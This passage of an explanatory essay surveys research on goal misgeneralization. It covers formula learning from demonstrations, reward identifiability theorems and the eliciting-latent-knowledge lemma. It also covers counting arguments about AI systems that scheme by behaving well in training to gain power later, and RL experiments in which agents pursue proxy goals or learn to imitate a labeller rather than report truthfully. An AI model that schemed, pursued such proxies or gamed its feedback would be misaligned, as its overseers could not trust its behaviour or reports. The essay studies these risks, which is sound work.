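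People are not perfectly efficient, so the program allows a demonstration's cost to be up to 1 + δ times the optimum. It eliminates a formula only if that formula permits a path whose cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. But with δ = 0.25, the threshold for the 11-step walk in the corridor is 11 / 1.25 = 8.8 steps. The 9-step alternative is above this threshold, so it no longer eliminates F p₁ ∧ F p₂, and the program again cannot determine whether the order matters.

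The method nevertheless worked with very inefficient demonstrations in a test with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to press a button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer without tilting it. Two demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality were enough, with δ = 0.7. The program proposed a formula, searched for a more efficient path that satisfied it, and added any such path to its data as an example of failure. Some of these paths reached the cup before the button. The third formula the program proposed was correct.

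The researchers had also included two irrelevant propositions, one of them for a region where the robot could hand over the cup. Both demonstrations passed through this region, but the program left it out of the learned formula because the visit had not made the path any longer. The size principle would have favored including it, because a clause requiring the visit would gain a factor of two from each demonstration. Both rules are reasonable, but the size principle treats regularity as evidence of intention, while the program's rule also requires a sign that the demonstrator went out of their way.

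### When the recording may be wrong

A program can also keep the preference for short formulas and change what counts as a fit. Fahim and colleagues' program accepts a formula if it fits any one of the possible versions of a recording. Allowing more truth values in a trace to be wrong can add candidate formulas but never remove them. The program also allows a certain share of demonstrations not to fit, and then looks for the smallest formula.

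In the researchers' main test, the true rule for an air conditioner was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC), meaning that whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on in the next step. They corrupted some of the traces and let the program misclassify up to a quarter of them. In three of four settings, it returned G(AC → occupied), meaning that the air conditioner is on only when the room is occupied. An existing learner that treated the corrupted traces as correct did worse, and in one setting it returned X hot, which requires only that the room be hot in the second step.

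The learned rule describes a real connection between occupancy and cooling but reverses its direction. An air conditioner that never turns on would satisfy it, however hot the room became. The learned rule is also much shorter than the true one, with four distinct subformulas instead of seven. The program's preference for short formulas has more influence when the data rules out fewer formulas, which may partly explain why it missed the rest of the true rule. In six further tests, the program recovered part of the true formula five times but never the exact formula.

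### Replacing the rule

*Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that lets users rewrite these rules. Its example is an algorithm for two processes that must never be in a "critical section" of the program at the same time. An analyst has recordings of the algorithm but no written specification. From such a recording, a standard learner can return a formula that means only that the first process begins at its first instruction. More recordings may not help, because every run begins that way.

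With ATLAS, the analyst can restrict the search to formulas of the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operators, and ask for as many mentions of the two critical sections as possible. From the same recording, the tool then returns G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), meaning that the two processes are never in their critical sections together. The analyst had to know what kind of property to look for, which illustrates why Zhang and colleagues intend the tool mainly for experts.

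The flight assistant that Rohin Shah and colleagues describe shows how far a new rule can help someone who knows less. From Alice's bookings, the assistant learned weights of (1, −5, 2) for cost, stops and night flights. A designer who reads these weights can see that the one for cost should be negative and limit the search accordingly.

But the weights (−1, −5, 2) still fit. They differ from Alice's true weights, (−1, −5, −3), only in favoring night flights. Alice booked a night flight both times, so a higher weight on night flights cannot make any other flight score higher than the ones she chose. A designer who doesn't know Alice also has no reason to rule out that she likes night flights. Finding the mistake would take another booking, in which she can choose between a night flight and a day flight that are otherwise the same.

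## What theorems say about goals that training cannot tell apart

Another booking could show whether Alice likes night flights, but no booking could show whether her weights are (−1, −5, −3) or (−2, −10, −6), because doubling every weight does not change how she ranks any list of flights. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh draw this distinction for numerical rewards in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it also applies to formulas and networks.

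### Two kinds of ambiguity

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states. They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when multiplying one by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other. With four states, for example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An observer can never tell which of these an agent has, but this "representational" ambiguity is harmless because both lead to the same optimal policies.

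Temporal logic has such duplicates too. Every trace satisfies both F(c ∨ e) and F c ∨ F e, or neither.

The "experimental" ambiguity that comes from observing too few environments can do harm. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x of a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is too, but less so. A second maze shows that y does attract the agent. A third shows how much, because there the agent chooses y, 4 steps away, over x, 11 steps away. The temporal formulas F c and F e are ambiguous in the same way, and a T-junction separates them.

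A constant reward, the same in every state, does not fit neatly into either group. It makes every policy optimal, so, like the formula "true", it is compatible with anything the agent does, in any number of environments. Amin and Singh class it as representational and make an exception for it in their definition of a successful algorithm, which must identify every other reward up to a change of units but may return anything if the agent's reward is constant.

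Amin and Singh's procedure for removing experimental ambiguity starts by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in a state or move to its partner. Each environment built this way halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same method finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which measures how much it values that state. This requires the ability to redesign the environment at will, which Amin and Singh consider unrealistic. In a more modest test, the experimenter could only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze where rewards ranged from 0 to 10. Among the methods that saw only one maze, even the best was wrong by more than 5 points about at least one square.

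Langosco and colleagues note that a similar problem arises for a network that learns from reward, when features that predict the reward in training stop predicting it later. They do not connect this to a particular kind of ambiguity, but only the experimental kind can cause goal misgeneralization, because a network that has learned a rescaled version of the intended reward will behave as intended everywhere.

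### A formal definition and a short proof

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem about training. In their framework, an environment can change in many ways, for instance in where the coin lies. I​ts designers train on a set S of these versions and reward the agent according to a utility function U. An agent is robustly capable on S if its policy is optimal for U in every version in S. Three definitions follow, in which Ũ stands for a rival utility function:

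- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if the same policies are optimal for both in every version in S.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some version in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U.
- An agent *goal misgeneralizes* on new versions if it is robustly capable on S with respect to U, and its policies in the new versions are optimal for some Ũ but very suboptimal for U.

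In the coin levels, let U reward reaching the coin and Ũ reward reaching the end. The same path is optimal for both in every training level. Now suppose the coin and the end are in opposite arms of a T-junction, and the run stops when the agent reaches either one. Every policy that is optimal for Ũ then goes to the end and earns nothing under U.

The definitions exclude harmless cases. A rescaled version of U cannot diverge from U. A constant utility is not ambiguous with U, because standing still is optimal under the constant utility but not under U.

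Lemma 1 concerns a training strategy that may output any agent that is robustly capable on S. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, this strategy may output an agent whose goal misgeneralizes.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Choose an agent that is optimal for Ũ in every version of the environment, including those outside S.
2. In every version in S, its policy is optimal for Ũ and therefore, by ambiguity, also optimal for U. The agent is robustly capable on S, so the training strategy may output it.
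3. By divergence, there is a version in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ is very suboptimal for U. This version lies outside S, because inside S the two functions have the same optimal policies.
4. In that version the agent is optimal for Ũ and very suboptimal for U, so it goal misgeneralizes.

These results hold whether or not the agent is a neural network. Likewise, if two formulas fit all the demonstrations and a program may return any formula that fits, it may return the wrong one.

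The proof also uses only half of the ambiguity condition. Every policy that is optimal for Ũ in training must also be optimal for U, but a policy that is optimal for U need not be optimal for Ũ. Suppose every training level has two equally short routes to the coin, and one of them crosses a red floor. An agent with the goal "reach the coin and never step on red" would be optimal for U in training, although U also allows the red route. If a later level puts the coin behind a red floor, the agent will not fetch it. So a proxy goal can be stricter than the intended one and still go unnoticed in training, like the extra fork rule in the table-setting experiment.

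### What the lemma assumes about training

The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that the strategy may output *any* robustly capable agent. Friedl and colleagues use "may" to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either of two agents. The lemma therefore shows that good results in training do not guarantee the right agent if the developers know nothing about which of the successful agents they will get. It does not imply that training will produce the wrong agent, or that it often does.

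Formula inference shows how a strategy can fail to meet the lemma's condition. In the coin levels, F(c ∧ e) fits the data, but Neider and Gavran's program favors shorter formulas, so it does not treat all fitting formulas alike. A network's inductive bias could have the same effect. If a certain kind of network reliably learned to go for coins whenever coins and level ends coincided, the lemma would not apply to it, however ambiguous the levels were.

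According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" can be certain to produce an honest agent. Ordinary training does not depend only on behavior in the required sense, because the architecture and the starting values of the parameters also affect which of two equally successful networks it reaches. The theorem is better read as meaning that if the training levels do not separate the two goals, a guarantee would have to come from knowledge of the inductive bias.

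Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about matters its developers cannot check. In one of their examples, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the training fits both the goal "give the correct label" and the goal "give the label the engineer would give". These goals lead to different labels when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. The lemma implies that a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce one that imitates the engineer.

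A companion theorem assumes that the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Under some technical conditions, every robustly capable agent then imitates the engineer, because the feedback rewards imitation. This is specification gaming, and it is certain under those conditions, whereas goal misgeneralization is only a risk. If the feedback is correct, imitation is no longer certain, but training still leaves the goal ambiguous.

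The definition has two weaknesses when applied to real networks. It requires optimal policies, so a CoinRun agent that occasionally dies in training cannot, strictly speaking, goal misgeneralize. It also gives no threshold for "very suboptimal", much as the definition that Rohin Shah and colleagues use gives none for "a little tuning".

### An agent's beliefs can be ambiguous too

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best according to an internal model of cause and effect. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment, but more than one model can do so.

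Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common types. Two types have a certain blood pressure, and the other three have a different one. The AI has learned how each treatment works for all of them. Then doctors want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the blood pressure of the first two types. Two models that agree on all the training data predict the following numbers of types that do well:

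| Model and treatment | First two types | Other three types | Total out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treatment A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 1, treatment B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 2, treatment A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Model 2, treatment B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An AI with model 1 will choose B, and an AI with model 2 will choose A. The models differ only on the last three types of patient, which nobody has observed at the new blood pressure. These types are like the combinations "coin alone" and "end alone", which never occur in the coin levels.

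Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision, which in this example amounts to a worst-case comparison. To rule out A, the observer must show that B does better even if all three unobserved types do badly with B and well with A. In that case B works for 2 types and A for 4, so A remains possible. Ruling out B requires the opposite assumption, under which A works for 1 type and B for all 5, so B remains possible too. If most patients already had the new blood pressure in training, the unobserved part would be smaller and the observer might be able to rule out one of the treatments. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But an observer who knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, cannot rule out any decision, whatever the data.

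These results assume that the observer knows the agent's utility. If the agent has internalized a proxy and nothing links this proxy to the utility the observer sees, the observer can infer nothing from the agent's behavior about its choices in a new environment. A partial link allows a weaker inference. For example, if the AI's own measure agrees with at least 90% probability whenever a patient does well by the intended measure, the observer can conclude that the AI values B at most 0.64 below A, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. The limit was 0.4 when the observer had the correct utility.

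A CoinRun agent that passes the coin and runs to the end could therefore have the goal of reaching the end, or it could have the goal of getting the coin and a belief that coins are always at the end. A program that infers formulas from traces avoids this second ambiguity because each trace records when the demonstrator was at the coin. The ambiguity would return if the traces recorded only what the demonstrator saw.

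### Counting the goals that fit

None of these theorems gives a probability. One way to get one is to count: if most of the goals that fit the training are bad, then perhaps training will probably produce a bad one. Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument of this form in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later and pursue other goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

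1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it earns reward as a means to an end.
3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to select a schemer.

Scheming would enlarge the candidate set even in the coin levels. The goal F(c ∧ ¬e), "reach a coin that isn't at the end", does not fit the demonstrations, and an agent cannot achieve it in any training level. But an agent with this goal might still collect the coin every time if it expected good behavior to get it into other levels later. For agents that plan this far ahead, all 16 goals of the form F β fit, including the 4 that a consistency check eliminates. No CoinRun agent reasons like this, so the argument applies to much more capable systems.

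Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith calls this argument "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope respond with a parody. Networks that merely memorize their training data can do anything at all on new data, whereas networks that generalize must do something specific. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, and we should expect training to produce one. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

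19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

This count works like 2^(2ⁿ − m) for the coin goals, with each training problem dividing the total by 19,999. Almost all of these functions answer new problems wrongly, yet networks trained on this task generalize. Wider networks can represent even more bad functions, but they usually generalize better, at least if researchers scale the training settings to match.

Networks can also learn bad solutions. In an experiment the essay describes, Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training set and no better than chance on the test set. Ordinary training avoided these bad solutions, even though many lay close to the solution it found, which scored 98.5% on the test set.

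Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favor one. The probabilities it assigns depend on how the possibilities are divided up. For example, if the only possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

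### Answers to the parody

The parody counts functions. In the discussion below the essay, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defend counting parameter settings instead, because training adjusts parameters and many settings can produce the same function. A simple function needs few parameters, and the rest can take any value without changing the result. A function that memorizes a long list of answers leaves fewer parameters free. Counting parameter settings therefore favors simple functions, and it correctly predicts that networks generalize. But another commenter points out that the simplest goal that fits the training need not be the intended one.

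CoinRun also shows a limit of the parody. The addition network's new problems were of the same kind as its training problems. Langosco and colleagues' agent did well on new levels with the coin at the end, so it had not memorized its training levels, but it failed when the coin was elsewhere. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance well, even when the test data looked fairly different. That is encouraging, but a score on different-looking data can show which of two goals a network has learned only if the goals call for different behavior on that data.

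The parody is less effective against the hazy argument than against the strict one. Someone who knew nothing about how networks learn could reasonably have taken overfitting seriously as a possibility, and many researchers did. Experiments then showed that networks generalize. This is a good reason to trust experiments over counts, but it doesn't show that someone without experiments should have been confident of that result.

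*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, takes a middle position and illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if one picks two random endpoints, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly distributed, so "random" has no meaning until someone specifies the process.

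A commenter objects that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any description, so the choice of description hardly matters. The essay's author replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes that produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce legs, but natural selection produces legs again and again. The author still grants that such counts are some evidence, though they deserve less weight the further they are from how training works.

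### The same dispute with formulas

With formulas, anyone can carry out the count. Suppose F c is the intended goal in the coin levels, and consider only goals that fit the demonstrations and require the agent to move. The share that F c makes up depends on what the list includes:

| What the list includes | Entries that fit | Share that mean F c |
|---|---|---|
| c or e alone | 2 | 1/2 |
| c and e, joined only by "and" | 3 | 1/3 |
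| Every way of writing a goal with at most one "and" or "or" | 10 | 3/10 |
| Every different meaning, using c and e | 4 | 1/4 |
| The same, with prohibitions added | 9 | 1/9 |
| Every different meaning, using c, e and the wall | 64 | 1/64 |

The third and fourth rows cover the same four meanings, but the third counts c, c ∧ c and c ∨ c separately, while the fourth merges them. More goals can be merged if the wall stands at the end in every level the agent will ever enter. The 64 goals in the last row then form only four groups that differ in practice, and the share rises from 1/64 to 1/4.

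The demonstrations and the agent are the same in every row, so the chance that the agent learns F c cannot vary from 1/2 to 1/64. Turning any of these counts into a probability requires a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each goal was before training. Amin and Singh make this explicit for rewards by measuring the remaining ambiguity as the volume of the set of rewards that fit and requiring the user to choose how to measure volume. This choice can be any prior.

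Belrose and Pope are therefore right that the strict argument gives no probability. But without a prior, the table doesn't make the intended goal likely either, so their figure of 0.1% has to rest on evidence about what training favors.

Belrose and Pope also give a different reason for optimism, which is that a system has no precise inner goal beyond its behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at little black dots, since both descriptions fit equally well where most dots are flies. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution only needed frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That is fair for a frog in its pond. But whether the frog snaps at black pellets dropped in front of it is a fact about its behavior, whatever one thinks about inner goals. Goal misgeneralization concerns facts of this kind.

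### What "simple" means for a network

The usual candidate for the missing prior is a preference for simplicity, but Belrose and Pope warn that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If "simple" means "short in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions", then it just means "likely" and explains nothing. They also cite networks' more specific bias toward low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when the input changes. Based on the corrected count, one could also call a function simple if many parameter settings produce it.

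For a single artificial neuron, we can calculate by hand how often random settings produce each of these meanings. The neuron receives c and e as 1 (true) or 0 (false), and answers "goal reached" if w₁c + w₂e + b is greater than 0. Suppose we pick w₁, w₂ and b uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and keep only the settings that give the right answers in training, which are "no" when c and e are both false and "yes" when both are true. If b = −t, the remaining settings of w₁ and w₂ cover an area of (1 − t²)/2 for c, the same for e, (1 − t)² for c ∨ e, and t²/2 for c ∧ e. Over t from 0 to 1, these areas average 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, so the four meanings account for 2/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the remaining settings.

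| Goal | Size of formula | Single changes that flip the answer | Share of settings, inputs 0 and 1 | Share of settings, inputs −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F c | 2 | 2 of 4 | 29% | 29% |
| F e | 2 | 2 of 4 | 29% | 29% |
| F(c ∨ e) | 4 | 2 of 4 | 29% | 21% |
| F(c ∧ e) | 4 | 2 of 4 | 14% | 21% |

The third column is a rough stand-in for frequency. It counts how often the answer flips when only one of c and e changes. All four goals tie on this measure. By formula size, F c and F e are simpler than the other two. By the number of settings, F(c ∨ e) is as simple as F c if the neuron receives "false" as 0, but only as simple as F(c ∧ e) if it receives "false" as −1. This last ranking therefore depends on how the input is encoded, even when the goals stay the same.

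A real network has millions of parameters, and training does not pick them at random, so these percentages are not predictions about CoinRun. F c and F e have equal values in every column, yet Langosco and colleagues' agent clearly favored the end of the level over the coin. If simpler features determine which goal an agent learns, as Langosco and colleagues expect, then neither the length of a formula nor the number of its rivals measures the relevant kind of simplicity.

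## Reinforcement learning agents trained where two goals coincide

Researchers can calculate a formula's length and count the competing formulas without training a network, but to find out which goal a network learns, they have to train it and test it where the goals require different behavior. They have mostly done this with small video games and mazes, where they can control which goals coincide.

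Retraining the same kind of agent with different random seeds gives a rough idea of the candidate goals. The seed is a number that determines chance events in training, such as the network's starting values and the levels the agent gets. If only chance decided between two goals that fit, agents with different seeds would often end up with different goals, so when nearly all of them end up with the same goal, something in the network or the training favors it.

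### Proxies that fit every training level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the level. The agent Langosco and colleagues trained usually ran past coins that were not at the end of the level, as did agents trained with other seeds. Of the four goals in the coin example, only F e predicts this behavior. An agent with the goal F(c ∨ e) would have taken the coin, because the coin comes first.

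The coin did attract the agent a little, though. An agent that runs to the end will sometimes touch a coin by accident, and Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see coins. The trained agent touched the coin more often than that.

"Keep going right" describes the agent's behavior better than "reach the end" or "reach the wall". When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest value to the spot in front of the wall. "Keep going right" was not on the list of four goals, or on the list of 64 that includes the wall. A formula program's list of propositions is complete by definition, but the best description of a network may use a proposition that nobody thought of.

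An agent trained in a maze behaved similarly. It controlled a mouse that had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In both games the agent learned to reach a position rather than an object, although "at the coin" and "at the end" are equally simple as formulas.

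### Color against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in another maze, so position could not serve as a proxy. They then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 test runs, not counting runs in which the red line was in the way. If the designers wanted lines rather than gems, the agent had learned the wrong goal.

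Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether this apparent preference for color over shape was real. They first noticed that the original test was flawed because the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, leaving only a few pixels of each object. The line disappeared in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem disappeared in about a fifth. So the agent may often have gone to the gem because it was the only object the agent could see.

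They then built smaller mazes in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Most also strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line.

The explanation they propose has to do with how the agent receives a picture, which is as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line is visible in two of the grids, and an agent can learn to look for it in either. An agent that uses only the green grid can't see a red line. Written as goals, "something bright in the red grid", "something bright in the green grid" and "a line" all fit the training, but they predict different choices:

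| Goal | Yellow gem or red line | Yellow gem or green line |
|---|---|---|
| F red | either | gem |
| F green | gem | either |
| F line | red line | green line |

In the first test, most agents behaved as F green predicts. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think that in the second test, the agents that relied on the green grid chose the green line and those that relied on the red grid chose the yellow gem. The line and the gem are equally bright in the green grid, so shape probably determined which one the green-grid agents chose.

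To check the explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, which suggests that the grid an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary. How strongly an agent preferred the green line to the red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the explanation is incomplete. It also fails for agents trained to find a red line. They had only one grid in which to look for it, yet they still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers have no explanation for this.

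These agents resemble random draws from a candidate set more than the CoinRun agents do, because different seeds produced different goals. But one agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, and no candidate of the form F β can express that preference. The ranking has three levels, while β can only sort objects into those that complete the goal and those that don't. A scoring rule describes the ranking better. For example, if an object gets two points for being a line and one for being visible in the green grid, the green line scores 3, the red line 2 and the gem 1.

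### Proxies that training contradicts

In the experiments so far, nothing in training contradicted the proxy. If the agents worked like a strict consistency check, one contrary example would eliminate it.

Langosco and colleagues tested this by placing the coin at random in some of the CoinRun training levels. In these levels, an agent earns the reward if it touches the coin on the way to the end, and nothing if it reaches the end without the coin. Together, these outcomes rule out every goal in the coin example except F c. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent ran past coins far less often than before, though it still did so sometimes. Increasing the percentage of such levels reduced this behavior further.

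*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) treats the 2% result as preventing the problem in CoinRun, but its experiments show that 2% is not always enough. In its version of the cheese maze, where the cheese is usually in the top left corner, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. A mouse trained on 100,000 levels may therefore still go to the corner even if 1,000 of them (1%) contradict that goal. In another maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to look for the cheese rather than the dish. The number of contradictory levels needed therefore depends on which features the two goals involve.

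Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains how an agent can still pursue a proxy after training in which some levels contradict it. Suppose the best possible result in each level is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a share α of the levels contradicts the proxy. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so it loses at most α on average. If training can end with any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, then training can end with this agent. With α = 0.02, for instance, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 2% of the reward. Like the lemma about ambiguous training, this theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible.

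It is fairer to compare networks with formula programs that tolerate exceptions. In the table-setting experiment, the program kept the fork rule although 4 of 71 demonstrations (almost 6%) broke it. The CoinRun agent improved greatly with a much smaller share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Any learner that weighs errors against something else, not just a network, can therefore keep a goal that some of its training data contradict.

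### Simple policies first

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) investigated what a network might weigh errors against. They simplified the cheese maze to an open 11 × 11 grid and placed the cheese at random in 40% to 70% of the training runs and in the top left corner in the rest.

Even with this much contrary evidence, the agents did not go straight for the cheese at first. They typically passed through distinct phases:

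1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top left corner, but takes a route through the cheese if the cheese lies on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The agents stayed in each phase for a long time and then changed quickly, though some skipped the second phase. A randomly placed cheese lies on a shortest path from the mouse to the corner only 29% of the time, so if the cheese is placed randomly in 60% of runs, a mouse in the second phase misses it in more than 40% of all runs.

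Elliott and colleagues explain the phases with an idealized learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the network's parameters. After n training runs, it prefers the group of similar settings with the smallest value of

nG + λ ln n,

where G is the average reward lost per run compared with the best policy, and λ measures complexity. λ is small if many nearby settings of the parameters do almost equally well, so this is a refined version of counting parameter settings. The first term grows faster than the second. A simple policy that loses some reward can therefore win early on, but a more complex policy that loses less will eventually overtake it. The switch happens when

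n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in G).

Suppose the policies differ by 100 in complexity and the simpler one loses 0.1 more reward per run. The switch then comes after about 9,100 runs. If the levels that contradict the simpler policy are a tenth as common, it loses only 0.01 more per run, and the switch comes after about 117,000 runs. In this model, the delay before the switch to the correct goal grows more than proportionally as contradictions become rarer.

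The researchers estimated λ for 25 agents and found averages of about 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, so complexity rose as the agents lost less reward. This supports the theory, but the grid is very small, and nobody has yet worked out how closely ordinary training follows the idealized learner. Still, the experiment shows that a contradicted proxy can be a stage of training, in which case the agent's final goal depends on when training stops.

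### Cheese in a larger region

Langosco and colleagues also varied how precisely the corner predicted the cheese. They placed the cheese at random within a square region in the upper right, with sides from 1 to 16 squares long. The larger the region, the better the mouse did when the cheese could be anywhere. But the region's position continued to influence the mouse until the region was quite large.

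Training with the cheese placed in a larger region rules out the goal "go to the corner square", because the cheese is usually elsewhere in the region, but it does not rule out "find cheese in the region". Let c mean that the mouse is at the cheese, and r that it is in the region. During training the mouse experiences r without c, which earns nothing, and r with c, which earns the reward, but never c without r. Two goals of the form F β ("eventually β") therefore remain, F c and F(c ∧ r). A mouse that searches the upper right for cheese may still be pursuing a goal that fits all its training.

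*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied these same agents more closely. The mice trained on the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 regions did not pursue cheese outside the upper right 5 × 5 squares, which is roughly what F(c ∧ r) predicts. The behavior of the mouse trained on the 5 × 5 region fit neither goal. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs in mazes where the cheese lay outside the region and the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. A mouse with the goal F c would have reached the cheese every time, and one with the goal F(c ∧ r) would have had no reason to pursue it.

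The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or from the point where the paths separated. Using three such distances, Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese.

This is a little like F(c ∨ e) at the T-junctions, where the distances also decided which way the agent went. But a perfect planner with that goal would consider only the number of steps. The trained mouse also seemed to respond to straight-line distance, even though a wall can make the route to a nearby object long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. A formula for this would need propositions about what is close by on the screen.

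### Useful steps that become goals

In the Keys and Chests game, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

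An agent that only collected keys would have earned no reward in training. But the goal "collect every key and open a chest with each one" fits the training mazes, because every key there opens a chest. This goal is impossible to achieve in the test mazes, so it predicts only part of what the agent did. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory suggest that it had learned to approach anything that looked like a key. Langosco and colleagues add that keys may be easier to learn about because the agent makes progress toward them more often than it receives rewards from chests.

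*Monster Gridworld*, from the goal misgeneralization paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues, is a similar case. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent that has one, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best plan is to collect shields while monsters are around and apples once the monsters are gone.

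Shah and colleagues trained one agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on runs of 200 steps. Trained agents often destroy all the monsters after about the first 25 steps. This agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced mazes without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on runs of 200 steps.

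The short runs contained the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent ate some apples and earned points for them, and it never earned a point for picking up a shield. Someone who read these records could work out that shields are only a means of protection. But reinforcement learning changes a network according to how much reward its behavior earns, and within 25 steps, treating shields as valuable in themselves reduced the agent's reward only slightly, so training put little pressure on the agent to stop.

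The agent also did not fully adopt the proxy. It collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps, but it did not pursue only shields. Shah and colleagues place its goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". A consistency check accepts or rejects each of these goals, whereas the agent's behavior was a compromise between them.

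In another of their examples, the contrary evidence comes only after the agent has become competent. An agent gets reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. It learns continually in the same environment. At first it is so bad at chopping that chopping faster always increases its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" lead to the same improvements. Once it is good enough, it cuts down nearly all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. In a version where trees cannot grow back after the last one is gone, the agent cuts them all down, so the evidence comes too late to be of use.

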